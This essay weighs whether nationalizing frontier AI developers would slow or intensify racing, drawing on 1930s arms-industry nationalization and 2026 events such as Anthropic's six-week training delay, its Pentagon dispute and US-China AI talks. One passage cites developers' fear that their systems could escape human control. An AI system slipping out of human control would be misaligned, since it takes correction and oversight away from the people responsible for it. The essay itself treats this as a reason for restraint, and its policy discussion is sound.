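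People who fear catastrophe from AI disagree about whether nationalization would reduce racing between companies more than it increased racing between states. Those who favor a single public project say it would put all the researchers on one team. The government could invite scientists from every country and promise publicly how it would use the results, so that other states would have less to fear. It would probably hire many of the companies' own safety researchers. Supporters also think governments have more reason than companies to care about harm to the public, and neglect it now out of ignorance.

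Opponents answer that the American government talks mostly about staying ahead of China, while the companies at least speak of benefits for everyone. They argue that a state project would look more like a weapons program, and that rivals might sabotage it, as the United States and Israel have sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. They also doubt that the government has enough people who understand the dangers, though they accept that this could change.

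The 1930s only partly support opponents of nationalization. Soviet and Japanese state ownership reassured neither country, so a public AI project is unlikely to reassure China merely because it is public. However, the record of the seven powers contains no clear case of a government arming because its neighbor had nationalized. Governments reacted to each other's weapons and intentions, as in the security dilemma. Nationalization might therefore alarm China less than opponents fear, unless it came with a bigger program.

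Chinese analysts may also learn less from a takeover than its opponents suppose. According to the Cairo Review, they already treat the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as evidence that Washington puts security above the companies' own values. Many American analysts think China's private AI companies are effectively state-owned. Each side can mistake the other's controls, including those meant for safety, for military preparation.

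### Where the comparison with arms makers fails

A government could stop work on battleships and heavy guns by ordering fewer, but an AI developer can grow without government orders. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million, far less than the $81 billion investors paid for its shares. Public use of Claude surged after the government stopped buying, according to Harris and Cho. Krupp depended on war orders, so it could not have defied its main customer so easily.

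Private customers also give AI developers reasons to hurry. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at one of the leading companies, describes how a lead helps a company extend it. The best model attracts the most users, whose activity supplies data for training the next one and whose payments help the company raise money for more computing power. Better models also help the company's programmers write the code for later ones. A company that falls behind loses some of each advantage, so the profit-motive theory may describe AI developers better than it described arms makers.

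Profit is not the only motive for building AI. OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a non-profit, before it could offer them much money, and many of the most important researchers are now rich enough to ignore another raise. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead partly because he thinks a leading company can pull others toward safer practices. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also makes rivals race harder. Employees of a nationalized developer could have the same ambitions.

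Nationalization could also slow AI development by accident. In jhallard's invented scenario, the government forces a company to remove limits from its model. Senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the company falls behind until the state has to rescue it. Schneier and Sanders would accept some departures, since they want to pay researchers as civil servants. The French air ministry, by contrast, paid private designers royalties to keep them.

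Events have not followed jhallard's scenario so far. Anthropic kept growing after its break with the Pentagon, though the government never forced it to retrain a model. If the scenario came true, a government that wanted to stay ahead would probably turn to another company. The country's AI industry would lose time without having chosen restraint.

Arms plants were also easier to separate from ordinary business. France took Renault's tank works and left its car factories alone. A general-purpose AI model cannot be divided like this, because the same system can write business software and look for weaknesses in a foreign network. A government that wanted the military part would have to take most of the company, so Fortune's warning about the scale of a takeover applies more strongly to AI than it did to guns.

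Many AI developers fear that their own systems could escape human control, and this fear favors restraint. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in late November that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, a government has a reason to slow down for its own safety, whatever its rivals do. The 1930s offer little guidance here, because bombers did not threaten the countries that built them.

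### Who was willing to slow down in 2026?

In 2026 the AI companies were more willing to slow down than the American government. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

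Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He does want to slow down, and he proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, limit the use of AI to build its successors, and let the government block training. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he thinks American companies usually have over Chinese ones.

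The delay was short, and outsiders could not check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. In its October share prospectus, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it does not verify the dates.

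Anthropic and its rivals also kept releasing products. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic released new models on 9 November and that OpenAI had new ones out by 19 November. After examining Anthropic's internal data with its permission, the research nonprofit METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it would still be moving quickly even with a six-week delay.

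Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay was announced. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of it.

Other industry leaders also asked for limits on 30 November, according to Ya Libnan. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to keep out small ones. He may be partly right, since compulsory audits cost a start-up proportionally more. But a power to block training would mainly affect the largest companies.

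In September Trump and President Xi Jinping of China both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that relies on the companies to police themselves, and no new law had followed two months later.

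Washington did open talks with Beijing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments planned to start by November. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The agreement he described covers how armies use AI and does not limit how fast anyone develops it.

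The companies' requests go against the strong version of the profit-motive theory, though caution can also serve a company's interests, since it loses less by slowing down if the law slows its rivals too. If the federal government had owned the leading AI companies in the autumn of 2026, their pace would have depended on a president who had refused to slow it.

### What an owner-state would need for restraint

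Public ownership would restrain AI development only if the government wanted restraint. France approved a larger arms program within a month of its nationalization law. A takeover would be more likely to slow AI development if the law creating the new agency put safety ahead of a national lead, though a later government could change that law.

A nationalized AI developer would also need scrutiny from people the government does not control. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public because a private company could refuse, speak out and sue. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the Pentagon had chosen its punishment first and found reasons later. About 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Staff on a classified government project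 could face prosecution for revealing what it was doing.

Secrecy would be a particular danger in a state laboratory, since the Soviet government published false military budgets for years while it owned every arms plant. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. A public laboratory would need such evaluators as much as a private one. It would also need published findings and a legislature able to question its managers. Trump's June order, by contrast, keeps the government's early tests of new models classified.

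A state that slowed AI development would risk losing its lead unless it had an agreement that its rivals could check. Supporters of state arms plants in the 1930s had counted on a disarmament convention, and their case weakened when the convention failed. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, has suggested an international body for AI modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, possibly with China as a member. The Cairo Review proposes starting with narrower steps, such as mutual warnings before dangerous models are released and reports of accidents.

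Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. His plan does not depend on who owns the companies. A law like the one Amodei proposes could give Washington the power to keep its side of an agreement while the companies stayed private.
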